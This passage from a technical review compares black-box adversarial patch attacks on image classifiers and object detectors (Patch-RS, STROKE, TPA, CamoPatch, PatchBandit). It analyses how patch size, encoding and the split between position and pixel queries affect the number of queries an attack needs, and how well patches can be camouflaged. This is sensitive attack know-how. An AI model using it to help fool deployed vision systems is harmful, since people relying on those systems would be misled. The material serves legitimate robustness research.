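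With $m=10{,}000$, the sum itself is about 12,800 queries. The first good value takes 15 queries on average, and the last takes about 2,300. The last ten take more than half of the total, so an attacker who can succeed with 140 good values instead of 150 needs fewer than half as many queries.

This is also why the proposition seems to contradict the measurements. With $m=50{,}000$, going from 50 pixels to 150 raises the bound from about 3,200 to about 11,000 queries, while the real attack got faster. The bound requires every chosen value to be good. The same sum gives about 2,500 queries if the attacker changes exactly 150 values and all of them must be good, but only about 550 if the attacker may change 450 values, needs only 150 good ones, and the others do no harm. The search is shorter with spare values because the attacker can stop before finding the last good values, which take the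 longest to find.

The proposition doesn't apply to a square patch, because moving the patch by one column exchanges a whole column of pixels, and moving it further may exchange every pixel in the patch. After placing the patch, the attacker also has to find good colours for it, which isn't necessary when each input has only one other value.

It also does not directly cover a deep network, which is approximately linear only in a small region around the image. Repainting a pixel in a corner colour can take the image well outside that region. The effect of one pixel may then depend on the attacker's changes to the others, in which case there is no fixed list of the best $m$ values.

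### Covering more area without adding parameters

Making a Patch-RS patch larger adds both area and colour values. In STROKE, the area can grow without adding colour values. For untargeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues used rectangles 24 pixels long, making them one pixel wide to cover a nominal 1% of the image and two pixels wide to cover 2%. If the rectangles don't overlap, about 21 cover the nominal area in either case, so the attacker chooses roughly the same number of positions, angles and colours.

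With a budget of 10,000 queries, doubling the patch area cut the mean number of queries from 1,469 to 796 on ResNet-50 and from 231 to 176 on VGG-16. It made practically no difference on ViT-B/16. The mean rose from 1,106 to 1,131, and the success rate fell from 95.8% to 95.2%, a difference of about three images out of 500.

In another test on ResNet-50, Gupta and colleagues measured how much STROKE gains from replacing rectangles after it has reached the coverage limit. With a 1% limit, adding rectangles alone fooled the network on 64.0% of images, and replacement raised this to 84.6%. With a 2% limit, adding rectangles alone fooled it on 95.6%, and replacement raised this to 99.4%. The attack therefore needed much less refinement with the larger area. The comparison slightly exaggerates this difference, because a higher limit also allows more rectangles, and so more queries, before replacement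 begins.

*PatchAttack* reports the largest range of sizes. Its TPA attack describes each patch by five numbers: two for its position on the photograph, one for the choice of texture and two for the part of the texture to copy. The number of parameters per patch doesn't depend on the patch's size. TPA adds patches one at a time until it succeeds or reaches a limit, which was ten in the targeted tests. On ResNet-50, with up to 50,000 queries, the results were:

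| Size of each patch | Success | Average area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| 4% of the image | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| 10% of the image | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

Increasing the patch size from 2% to 10% of the image cut the mean number of queries by 76%, and the three other networks in the test show nearly the same pattern. Dividing the covered area by the patch size gives roughly 4 patches per image at 2%, 2.5 at 4% and 1.5 at 10%. Larger patches reduce the number of queries because the attacker needs fewer of them and because each takes fewer queries to place, about 2,400 at 10% compared with 4,000 at 2%. The small area allowed also helps explain why TPA did so badly in the test by Croce and colleagues, where it could use only a single patch covering 3.2% of the image.

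For untargeted attacks, however, smaller patches did slightly better. With up to eight patches of 2%, TPA needed a mean of 983 queries on ResNet-50 and covered 3.1% of the image. With up to four patches of 4%, it needed 1,137 queries and covered 5.1%. Both settings allowed the same total area, and the smaller patches did better on all four networks. One possible reason is that a 2% patch is often large enough for an untargeted attack, but the experiment doesn't test this.

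### A fixed patch at three sizes

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied size without any search over the patch's pixels. They took ready-made universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels, shrank them to 25 × 25 and 10 × 10, and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel position in each direction. For two of the patches, which targeted the classes "plate" and "electric guitar", they report these success rates on images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly:

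| Patch size | Share of the image | Plate: fooled in at least one position | Guitar: fooled in at least one position | Plate: fooled in a random position | Guitar: fooled in a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% | 39% | 32% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% | 19% | 19% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | – | – |

Even the smallest patch fooled the classifier in at least one position on about 70% of the images. (The paper says that a 10 × 10 patch covers "barely 2%" of the image, but 0.2% is correct.) The largest drop in the true class's confidence also depended only moderately on patch size. For the plate patch, it averaged 0.62 at 50 × 50 and 0.45 at 10 × 10.

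These figures measure how much harm a patch of each size can do, not how many queries an attacker needs to make one. Kimhi and colleagues used patterns that someone else had already optimized with gradients, and they tried every position on their grid instead of stopping at the first success. The random-position results come closer to a query count, since pasting the patch once takes one query. For the plate patch, one query was enough on 39% of images at 50 × 50 and on 19% at 25 × 25. On most images, the smaller patch still works in some position, but the attacker has to search for it.

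Shrinking a patch also blurs a pattern made for the larger size, so a 10 × 10 patch designed at that size might do better. The benchmark seems much smaller than its description suggests. Testing ten patches at three sizes on fifty thousand images would require over ten billion placements, even excluding those that run off the image. The paper reports between 100 and 150 million, about 1% as many.

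### Starting small and growing

A larger patch saves queries but makes the attack easier to see. *Pixle* (2022) reports this trade-off for an attack that moves existing pixels instead of painting new ones. With larger patches, the attack needed fewer iterations but changed the image more, because it stopped at the first success even if moving fewer pixels would have been enough.

PatchBandit, the attack on object detectors from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, starts with a small patch. If the detector's confidence in the original object hasn't reached a new low for a set number of iterations, the attacker enlarges the patch to the next size and continues from the enlarged pattern. The attack succeeds only if it lowers this confidence by at least 0.25 and to below 0.10.

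The researchers compared the growing patch with patches of a fixed size on two convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The images are 416 pixels wide and high, so 80 pixels is a much smaller share of the width than it would be on an ImageNet photograph:

| Patch | YOLOv5: success | Median area | Median queries | Faster R-CNN: success | Median area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
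| Fixed, 80 × 80 | 48.2% | 3.7% | 441 | 66.2% | 3.7% | 111 |
| Fixed, 160 × 160 | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 | 79.6% | 14.8% | 111 |
| Growing | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |

The paper gives two different query counts for the same settings, such as 49 and 1,079 for the growing patch on YOLOv5. For both detectors, the larger count is always 22 times the smaller one plus 1, so the smaller one seems to be the number of iterations, each using 22 queries. This report converts the two medians for the 80 × 80 patch to queries because the paper gives only the smaller count for them. The paper also tests a transformer-based detector, but its two counts are identical, so it isn't clear whether they are iterations or queries.

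On YOLOv5, the large fixed patch needs less than a third as many queries as the small one and succeeds much more often. The median query counts have to exclude failed attacks because the small patch failed on more than half of the images. The growing patch has the highest success rate on both detectors and usually stays smaller than the large fixed patch, but on YOLOv5 it takes eight times as many queries.

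The search uses some of these queries to improve patches that are still too small. Growing the patch after a shorter wait cut the median on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 529 queries, with the same median area and almost the same success rate. On Faster R-CNN, where the smallest size was often enough, growing the patch sooner saved only 22 queries and more than doubled the median area, from 0.9% to 2.1%.

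## How does the encoding of the patch change the cost?

After choosing a patch's size, an attacker must choose its encoding, which is a list of numbers the search may change and a rule for turning them into pixels. CamoPatch uses 700 numbers to draw 100 circles on a 40 × 40 square, while tuning every colour value of the same square directly would involve 4,800 numbers.

Encoding a patch with fewer numbers does not necessarily reduce the queries an attack needs. Patch-RS, which tunes every pixel, succeeds more often than several attacks that tune fewer than ten numbers per patch. This is possible because the encoding rules out some patches, possibly including every one that would fool the classifier, and also determines how often a random change improves the patch.

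### What each encoding rules out

The counts below are for a single patch and include its position:

| Encoding | Numbers to tune | What the attacker can't make |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 square, any colours | 4,802 | Nothing that fits in the square |
| 40 × 40 square, corner colours only (Patch-RS) | 4,802 | Greys, pastels and other intermediate colours |
| 100 semi-transparent circles (CamoPatch) | 702 | Fine detail across the whole patch |
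| Curved scratch in one colour | 9 | Solid areas and patterns |
| Rectangle in one colour | 7 | Any pattern |
| Piece of a ready-made texture (TPA) | 5 | Patterns that aren't in the collection |
| Grey rectangle | 4 | Any pattern or colour |
| Semi-transparent logo | 3 | Any other picture |

The first two rows have the same number of values, but each colour value in Patch-RS has only two possible settings instead of 256. Storing the pattern takes 4,800 bits with corner colours and 38,400 with free colours. The number of values is therefore only a rough measure of how much an encoding restricts the attacker.

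The rectangle is the oldest encoding in the table. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) studies how classifiers cope with occlusions, changes in lighting and other alterations that leave the correct label the same. Its occlusion search uses the Metropolis method, which proposes random changes, always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse. The search optimizes the rectangle's shape and position but not its contents. A plain rectangle is poorly suited to targeted attacks because it can hide features of the original class but can't add features of the target class.

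The logo has even fewer numbers. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, blend a university or conference logo into the photograph, as a copyright owner might. If $H$ is a colour value in the photograph and $W$ the value in the logo above it, the result is

$$G=\frac{\alpha W+(255-\alpha)H}{255}$$

Jia and colleagues' attack tunes only the logo's opacity $\alpha$ and its two coordinates. They keep $\alpha$ between 100 and 200, so 22% to 61% of the photograph beneath the logo shows through. A 40 × 40 logo on a 224 × 224 image has 34,225 possible positions and, if opacities are whole numbers, 101 possible values of $\alpha$, or about 3.5 million combinations. The attack can't succeed if none of these combinations fools the classifier, however many queries it makes.

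Their results suggest that this limit matters unless the logo is large. On ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, university logos fooled the network on 97% of images when they filled four ninths of the image, but on 66% when they filled one sixteenth. Even the smaller logo has nearly eight times the area of the 20 × 20 patch with which Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images.

A search over three numbers can still get stuck. Jia and colleagues first tried basin hopping, which repeatedly jumps to a random nearby point and then searches for the lowest loss around it. It usually ended in a local optimum, so they ran it on a population of candidates and added crossover. With conference logos at the smallest size, this raised the success rate on ResNet-101 from 47% to 58%. Basin hopping alone had therefore missed a working position and opacity for at least 11% of the images. The paper's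 abstract says that the attack needs only "a few queries", but its tables give success rates, so they don't show how many queries searching over only three numbers saves.

The scratch comes from Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*. They draw straight lines or parabolic Bézier curves on the image. Three points define such a curve:

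$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve runs from $P_0$ to $P_2$ and bends towards $P_1$. If the width is fixed, the six coordinates of the three points and the three values of a single colour make up the nine numbers in the table.

Scratches covering less than 5% of the pixels reached the chosen wrong label on 98.77% of ImageNet images and 97.20% of CIFAR-10 images, both with ResNet-50 models. When Jere and colleagues allowed only one colour, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 66%, but the attack needed about a tenth as many queries as comparable attacks. One would expect this trade-off from a restrictive encoding, where the attack either works quickly or fails. These results aren't direct evidence about square patches, because a scratch can run across the image and touch several sensitive areas.

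### Borrowing a pattern from the target class

TPA gets much more out of five numbers because one of them selects a whole texture. Its dictionary, described in *PatchAttack*, contains 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To make the textures for one class, its designers took training photographs of that class and ran them through VGG19, a convolutional network. They masked out the regions that contributed little to the classification and recorded which of the network's features tend to occur together. If $F_a(p)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $p$, the record is

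$$G_{ab}=\sum_p F_a(p)\,F_b(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it keeps information about texture and discards the object's layout. The designers sorted these records into 30 clusters per class. For each cluster, they changed an image of random noise over 10,000 steps until its record matched the cluster's average.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, points out that the attacker has to obtain or generate the textures before the first query. TPA's query count therefore leaves out the 300,000 optimization steps needed for one target class. The attacker also needs a trained network and suitable photographs. TPA is partly a transfer attack, since it relies on textures from VGG19 also influencing the target model.

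*PatchAttack* compares the textures with plain rectangles on ResNet-50. The untargeted attacks had 10,000 queries and the targeted ones 50,000:

| Patches | Numbers per patch | Untargeted: after-attack accuracy | Area covered | Targeted: success | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, Metropolis sampling | 4 | 0.4% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 71.5% |
| Grey rectangles, reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.0% | 6.6% | – | – |
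| Coloured rectangles, reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Textured squares of 2% each (TPA) | 5 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 97.6% | 7.8% |

Letting the attack choose each rectangle's colour adds three numbers per rectangle to the search, but it reduced the average area needed across four networks from 6.7% to 5.4%. The larger search space evidently contained better patches that the attack could still find.

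For targeted attacks, what the numbers in the encoding describe matters far more than how many there are. A coloured rectangle takes seven numbers and a textured square five, but the textured squares succeeded nearly four times as often while covering less than half the area. *PatchAttack* attributes this to the texture also supplying information about the target class, whereas a plain rectangle only removes information about the true class.

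The published query counts for the rectangles don't show which method is faster. The Metropolis version takes all 10,000 samples and picks the best. The reinforcement-learning versions also try to reduce the covered area, so they keep querying after the classifier first makes a mistake. This goal may also partly explain why they cover less area than Metropolis sampling.

### The same pixels with a different start

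Two attacks that encode a patch with the same numbers can need different amounts of searching if they start from different patterns or propose different changes. Croce and colleagues tested this for 20 × 20 patches by separately adding Patch-RS's starting mosaic of squares and its late single-channel updates to the Square Attack.

| Start | Single-channel updates | VGG: success | Median queries | ResNet: success | Median queries |
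|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | No | 85.6% | 533 | 78.5% | 458 |
| Stripes | Yes | 85.7% | 533 | 79.1% | 458 |
| Squares | No | 87.1% | 429 | 78.9% | 438 |
| Squares | Yes | 87.8% | 429 | 79.5% | 438 |

On VGG, starting from squares reduces the median number of queries by 104, or about a fifth. The median varied by 22 to 40 queries between seeds, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On ResNet, the difference of 20 queries is smaller than the variation between seeds.

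The single-channel updates can't affect the median query count because they start at query 6,000, long after the attack has fooled half of the images. They raise the final success rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points across four comparisons, but each gain is smaller than the typical variation between seeds, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

### Painting a frame with squares

The choice of updates matters much more for an adversarial frame around the edge of the image. A frame two pixels wide has 5,328 colour values to search, but its position is fixed.

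Croce and colleagues first used the Square Attack's updates. These have to fit inside the frame, so the largest possible square is 2 × 2 pixels, and the updates shrink to single pixels after a quarter of the budget. Updates this small rule out the large early steps that make random search efficient.

Their alternative, Frame-RS, picks a pixel in the frame and uses it as the corner of a larger square. It paints only the part of the square that lies inside the frame. A 9 × 9 square at the top edge, for example, repaints a strip of 2 × 9 pixels. With 10,000 queries, the untargeted results were:

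| Pixel updates | VGG: success | Median queries | ResNet: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares that fit inside the frame | 77.8% | 1,292 | 80.7% | 1,039 |
| SignHunter, which doesn't depend on the frame's shape | 79.9% | 882 | 88.7% | 964 |
| Squares that overlap the frame (Frame-RS) | 90.2% | 763 | 94.0% | 588 |

The better updates cut the median by about 40% on both networks without changing the number of colour values. For targeted attacks with a frame three pixels wide and 50,000 queries, the success rate rose from 32.9% to 65.7% on VGG and from 47.5% to 88.0% on ResNet.

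Frame-RS also starts from random pixels instead of stripes and uses single-channel updates, so the overlapping squares don't account for all of the improvement. But those two changes gained only about two percentage points for the square patch on VGG, compared with twelve here, so most of the improvement probably comes from the shape of the updates.

A white-box attack using frames of the same widths fooled both networks on every image, so a working frame always existed. Every failure in the table occurred because the search did not find one.

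### One hundred circles or three hundred

With more circles, CamoPatch can draw finer detail but has more numbers to tune (2,100 for 300 circles). In Williams and Li's tests, the four best settings all used 100 circles rather than 300.

Williams and Li tried 16 combinations of settings, eight of them with 100 circles, and print results only for the best four, which all had 100 circles. If the number of circles made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 4% of the time. The four left VGG-16 with accuracies from 9.64% to 12.88%, so every version with 300 circles must have left it with at least 12.88%.

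In this test, CamoPatch's search performed poorly with 300 circles (2,100 numbers), but another search might not. CamoPatch adds noise of size $\sigma$ to all the numbers at once, so a step with the same $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{3}\approx1.7$ times as long with 300 circles as with 100. Williams and Li tried only $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$. A smaller step, or one that changes only a few circles, might work better with 300 circles.

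### Which encodings can hide a patch

An encoding that is good enough for fooling the classifier may be useless for camouflage. Williams and Li measured the distance between each successful patch and the part of the photograph that it covers:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Adv-watermark | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Patch-RS, modified to reduce the distance | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
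| Patch-RS | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Single-colour rectangles | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Williams and Li must have rescaled these distances, perhaps by dividing them by the largest possible one, $\sqrt{4800}\approx69$, which would give the root-mean-square difference per colour value. As a plain Euclidean ($l_2$) distance in colour values between 0 and 1, 0.63 would mean a typical difference of 0.009 across the 4,800 values, or about two of the 256 levels in an image file. Nobody would notice such a patch, and corner colours couldn't produce it on an ordinary photograph.

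On this reading, simple arithmetic shows why the modified Patch-RS can't hide its patches. Suppose a colour value in the photograph is $v$. A corner colour must replace it with 0 or 1, so the smallest possible error is the smaller of $v$ and $1-v$. For a medium grey, the error is 0.5 whichever the attacker chooses. If the photograph's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best corner patch has a root-mean-square error of

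$$\sqrt{\int_0^1\min(v,1-v)^2\,dv}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx0.29$$

Choosing 0 or 1 at random gives an error of $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.58$. The modified Patch-RS has an error of 0.42 on VGG-16, between the errors for random and perfect choices, which makes sense because its patch also has to fool the classifier. Even perfect choices would give an error three times CamoPatch's 0.09. The attacker could do better only by moving the patch to a part of the photograph where most values are already close to 0 or 1.

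The exact scale is uncertain. Williams and Li also report an absolute difference between patch and photograph of 0.11 for CamoPatch on VGG-16. An average absolute difference can't exceed the root-mean-square difference over the same values, so at least one of the two measures must use another scale. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the individual figures.

Adv-watermark has the second-lowest distance, although it doesn't try to reduce it. Its blending always leaves some of the photograph visible. The tradeoff is a much lower success rate than CamoPatch's. The distances cover only successful patches, so they come from a different set of images for each method.

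The camouflage itself doesn't have to reduce the success rate. The modified Patch-RS fooled each classifier exactly as often as the original version.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of what people notice. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels looks grey from far enough away and might blend into a grey wall, but each of its colour values differs from the wall's by about 0.5. Corner colours may therefore hide a patch somewhat better than the distances suggest, though probably not when someone looks at a small image up close.

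### Do fewer numbers mean fewer queries?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule about how the encoding changes the cost. In Williams and Li's comparison, Patch-RS succeeded more often than the rectangles, Adv-watermark and TPA on all three standard classifiers, even though each of those other attacks tunes only a tiny fraction as many numbers as Patch-RS.

This comparison is limited because it measures success only after 10,000 queries. An attack that optimizes three numbers may have found most of its successes in the first few hundred queries and then run out of useful patches to try. The attacks also use different search algorithms, so a poor result for TPA may be due to slow reinforcement learning as much as to a restrictive dictionary.

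Other results favor shorter encodings. STROKE describes about 21 rectangles with roughly 126 numbers and needed far fewer queries than Patch-RS on VGG-16, but its task was easier because it can spread its rectangles over the image. GenAttack became much faster with coarser noise, but its mutation steps also changed. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of values.

Patch-RS can handle a long list of values because it never has to choose them all at once. A 20 × 20 patch has 1,200 colour values, but the search begins with a 12 × 12 square that has 81 possible places and eight possible colours, which gives 648 possible changes. As the squares shrink, the search can adjust finer detail. CamoPatch uses fewer numbers, but every update to the circles changes all 700, so a bad change to one circle can offset an improvement to another.

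An encoding with fewer values should therefore save queries only if it can still produce many working patches and the search can reach them by small improvements. A single logo often can't produce many working patches, and confining squares to a narrow frame makes it harder for the search to improve in small steps. To measure the effect of the number of values alone, researchers would have to run the same search on the same images with patches of equal area, adjust the step size for each encoding and record the number of queries to the first success. The circle test comes closest, but it kept the same two step sizes and measured accuracy only after the full 10,000 queries.

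## How should queries be divided between position and pixels?

However a patch is encoded, the attack must also choose its position, and each query used to test a new position leaves one fewer for improving the pattern. In 10,000 queries, Patch-RS tests about 2,000 moves, which cover at most 5% of the 205 × 205 = 42,025 possible positions for a 20 × 20 patch.

The share of positions where a patch works matters more than the total number of positions. If a patch fools the classifier in 1% of positions, random guessing finds one after about 100 tries, whether there are 42,025 positions or a quarter as many. But this share changes whenever the attacker changes the pixels.

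### A move has to make up for lost tuning

Suppose the pixel updates so far have lowered the margin by $g$ at the current position, and a share $c$ of this benefit would survive a move. Let $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ be the margins that the untuned patch would give at the two positions. A greedy attacker accepts the move only if

$$b_{\text{old}}-b_{\text{new}}>(1-c)\,g$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $c=1/3$. Early in the attack, when tuning has lowered the margin by 0.3, a new position must be better by 0.2 to be accepted. Once tuning has lowered the margin by 1.5, a new position must be better by 1.0. The attacker therefore rejects more and more positions that would have been better after a little tuning.

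This suggests testing many positions early and fewer later, although the best position for an untuned patch poorly predicts the best position for a tuned one.

### Patch-RS at five ratios

Croce and colleagues tested how often Patch-RS should try to move the patch. They ran untargeted attacks with 20 × 20 patches, 10,000 queries and five seeds:

| Position updates : pixel updates | VGG: success | Mean queries | Median queries | ResNet: success | Mean queries | Median queries |
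|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 76.8% | 3,414 | 779 | 72.0% | 3,655 | 731 |
| 4:1 | 82.4% | 2,816 | 485 | 75.3% | 3,248 | 443 |
| 1:1 | 86.8% | 2,301 | 352 | 79.6% | 2,764 | 316 |
| 1:4 | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| 1:9 | 87.5% | 2,261 | 542 | 78.4% | 2,961 | 533 |

The best ratio depends on what the attacker wants. An even split has the lowest median on both networks, 18% below the median for the 1:4 ratio on VGG and 28% below it on ResNet. These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. The 1:4 ratio's final success rate is one percentage point higher than the even split's on VGG and practically equal to it on ResNet.

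On VGG, the even split (1:1) is faster than 1:4 on the easier images but slower on the rest. Its median query count is lower, but its successful attacks average about 1,130 queries, compared with 1,070 at 1:4. The even split therefore suits an attacker who can give up on a difficult photograph and try another. An attacker who has to fool a particular photograph has a slight reason to prefer 1:4, the ratio Croce and colleagues chose.

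Splitting each VGG median into its two kinds of query shows how far one can replace the other:

| Ratio | Position updates by the median | Pixel updates by the median |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 701 | 78 |
| 4:1 | 388 | 97 |
| 1:1 | 176 | 176 |
| 1:4 | 86 | 343 |
| 1:9 | 54 | 488 |

Each row lists the updates needed to fool half of the images. Going from 1:9 to 1:4 reduces the total sharply, adding 32 position updates and removing 145 pixel updates. Going from 1:4 to 1:1 reduces it further, adding 90 and removing 167. Going from 1:1 to 4:1 increases the total because it adds 212 position updates and removes only 79 pixel updates.

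The test probably exaggerates the damage from too many position updates, because Patch-RS shrinks its squares according to the total number of queries, not the number of pixel updates. By query 2,000, when the squares shrink to single pixels, it has made about 200 pixel updates at 9:1, compared with about 1,600 at 1:4. A schedule tuned for the 9:1 ratio would keep the squares large for longer.

The results for the other two pixel methods fit this explanation. On VGG, going from 1:4 to 9:1 costs Patch-RS 11 percentage points and the Square Attack version 14, but it costs SignHunter, which has no step-size parameter to tune, only 8. On ResNet the differences are smaller. (Croce and colleagues write that the three methods rank the same at every ratio, but at 9:1 on VGG SignHunter beats the Square Attack version, 74.9% to 71.4%. Patch-RS does have the highest success rate throughout.)

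All five ratios stay constant during the attack. An attacker could start with an even split and shift towards pixel updates after a few hundred queries, which might combine the low median query count of 1:1 with the final success rate of 1:4. The published test doesn't include this schedule. It also doesn't cover targeted attacks, so the 1:9 ratio that Patch-RS uses for them is based only on reasoning about the larger patch and query budget.

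### Simulated annealing or greedy search?

CamoPatch also does better with four pixel updates per position update than with one. In Williams and Li's test on VGG-16, the classifier's accuracy after the attack was 9.64% at 1:4 and 12.88% at 1:1, a larger gap than for Patch-RS. A likely reason is that CamoPatch sometimes accepts a harmful move, and at 1:1 it has only one query to adapt the circles before it tests the next position. Every run used all 10,000 queries, so the 1:1 split may still have produced a first success sooner, as it did for Patch-RS.

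Williams and Li also replaced this acceptance rule, simulated annealing, with a greedy one and left the rest of CamoPatch unchanged:

| Classifier | Success with annealing | Success with greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.30% | 90.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.00% | 90.00% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 87.02% | 83.02% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 94.00% | 90.00% |

Annealing makes almost no difference on the two standard classifiers. On the other two, whose training included images altered to fool them, it raises the attack's success rate by four percentage points. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attack fails on 6% of images instead of 10%.

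Another result suggests that annealing does little on VGG-16. Lowering the starting temperature from 300 to 100 left an accuracy of 10.79%, a worse result for the attack than either greedy search or the standard setting. The result should have fallen between those two, because the attack accepts fewer harmful moves at a lower temperature. Either the relation between temperature and accuracy isn't simple, or differences of one percentage point are mostly noise. It is hard to tell which, because the paper reports a variance of 0.03 for the standard setting in one table and 1.0 in another.

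Greedy search fails on 10% of images for both versions of ResNet-50, but annealing helps on only one of them, so the number of difficult images alone doesn't determine whether annealing helps. The scale of the loss could explain the difference. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so a bad move may raise their margin by less, and annealing would then accept more bad moves at the same temperature. If so, the standard classifiers might benefit from a higher temperature, but Williams and Li tried only temperatures of 100 and 300.

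The gain also came with more visible patches on WideResNet-50-2, where the average distance from the photograph rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Williams and Li attribute this increase to the additional images that annealing attacked successfully, which needed larger changes. The increase doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about misclassification.

### Changing both in one query

Some attacks don't divide their queries between position and pixels. STROKE, by Gupta and colleagues, draws the location, angle and colour of each proposed rectangle together. This works well because a plain rectangle has no pattern that a move could spoil, and all the other rectangles stay where they are. A tuned square patch does have such a pattern, so if the attacker repaints part of it and moves it in the same query, a bad move can cancel the benefit of a good change to the pixels.

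The strongest reported result for a joint search comes from *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, whose attack on face recognition needed only a few dozen queries and beat attacks that changed only the pixels or only the position. However, its search chooses the position, some weights and a step size, and the attack then generates the pattern from the weights and step size. Patch-RS has to find 1,200 colour values by querying, so a joint search wouldn't reduce the number of queries it needs to dozens.

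### What position alone can do

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), the paper that introduced LOAP, notes that most earlier attacks put the patch in a random or fixed place. In the benchmark by Kimhi and colleagues, random positions were much less successful than the best one, with success rates of 39% versus 84% for the 50 × 50 plate patch and 32% versus 94% for the guitar patch.

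The guitar patch works somewhere on more images than the plate patch but in fewer positions on each, so it is the better choice for an attacker who can search for a position and the worse one for an attacker who has one try. On images with at least one working position, the average share of positions that work is about 46% for the plate and 34% for the guitar. At 25 × 25 pixels, the share falls to about 24% for both. These estimates come from dividing the random-position figure by the best-position figure, and they are rough because the two figures may come from different sets of images.

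According to the journal version, which Kimhi and colleagues published in December 2025, the benchmark covers only 2,000 images and two patches. That comes to about 118 million placements at the three sizes, in line with the reported total. The researchers chose these two patches because they had the highest best-position success in a trial on 50 images, so 84% and 94% are probably higher than a typical patch would reach.

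In the same trial, testing every second position in each direction gave the same results as testing every position. That cuts an exhaustive search for a 50 × 50 patch from 30,625 queries to 7,744. It doesn't help a random search much, because skipping positions leaves the share of positions that work about the same. An attacker with 10,000 queries who used 7,744 to find the best position for one pattern would have little left to improve the pattern.

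### Can a segmentation model choose the position?

An attacker may be able to find a good position without querying the target. Kimhi and colleagues use a segmentation model, a network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or the background. A pixel's object score is $1-g_b$, where $g_b$ is its background probability. For each possible position, the attacker adds up the scores of the pixels under the patch, then chooses the position with the highest total.

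For the 50 × 50 plate patch, the success rates were:

| Classifier | Random position | One of four preset positions | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

Guidance beats random placement on every classifier and in all 25 comparisons that the paper tabulates for three patches at two sizes. But Kimhi and colleagues overstate the average gain, which they give as 8 percentage points, since no comparison in the table shows more than 7. The average over all 25 is 4 points, with about 5 at 50 × 50 and 3 at 25 × 25. The text also reports a 9-point gain for a 10 × 10 patch on ResNet-18, but the graphs it refers to don't include that size.

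Guidance therefore achieves only a small part of the gain available from the best position. On ResNet-50, it adds 7 percentage points for the plate patch and 4 for the guitar patch, while the best position would add 45 and 62.

This probably saves only the queries needed for a few random tries. If the plate patch worked in 46% of positions on each of the 84% of images where it works at all, two random tries would fool 60% of images. The share of working positions varies between images, which lowers the 60%, but it shouldn't take many random tries to match the 46% reached with guidance.

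The journal version acknowledges that the method misses the best position on a significant portion of images and gives two reasons. First, some parts of an object, such as a dog's head, matter more than others, but a segmentation model that scores all parts of the dog highly doesn't identify which matter most. Second, a patch can also work by adding a new object to the picture, and it may then work just as well beside the dog as on top of it.

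Other attacks choose the patch's position differently. *IAP* (2025) fixes the position by combining a map of the regions that matter for the true class with a map of where people would notice changes, then optimizes the pixels with gradients. PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, favours high-contrast places near the object, which it locates using an annotated box. An ImageNet classifier returns only class scores, so an attacker who wants to locate the object needs a second model or has to look at the photograph.

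The segmentation model in the benchmark was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 object classes, so it may treat many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as background. Running it uses no queries, but the attacker needs a model that recognizes the relevant objects.

None of these results measures how many queries a guide would save inside Patch-RS or CamoPatch. The benchmark's patches were finished before they were placed, whereas a score-based attacker starts with a random pattern. At the 1:4 ratio, a median Patch-RS attack on VGG uses about 86 of its 429 queries on position, so a guide that only replaced those queries would save 20%. It could save more if pixel updates were more effective from the start in a good position, but the attack could require more queries if the guide kept the patch in a bad one. To reduce that risk, an attacker could use the guide only to choose the starting position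 and let the search move the patch from there.

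## Can score-based search find one patch that works on many images?

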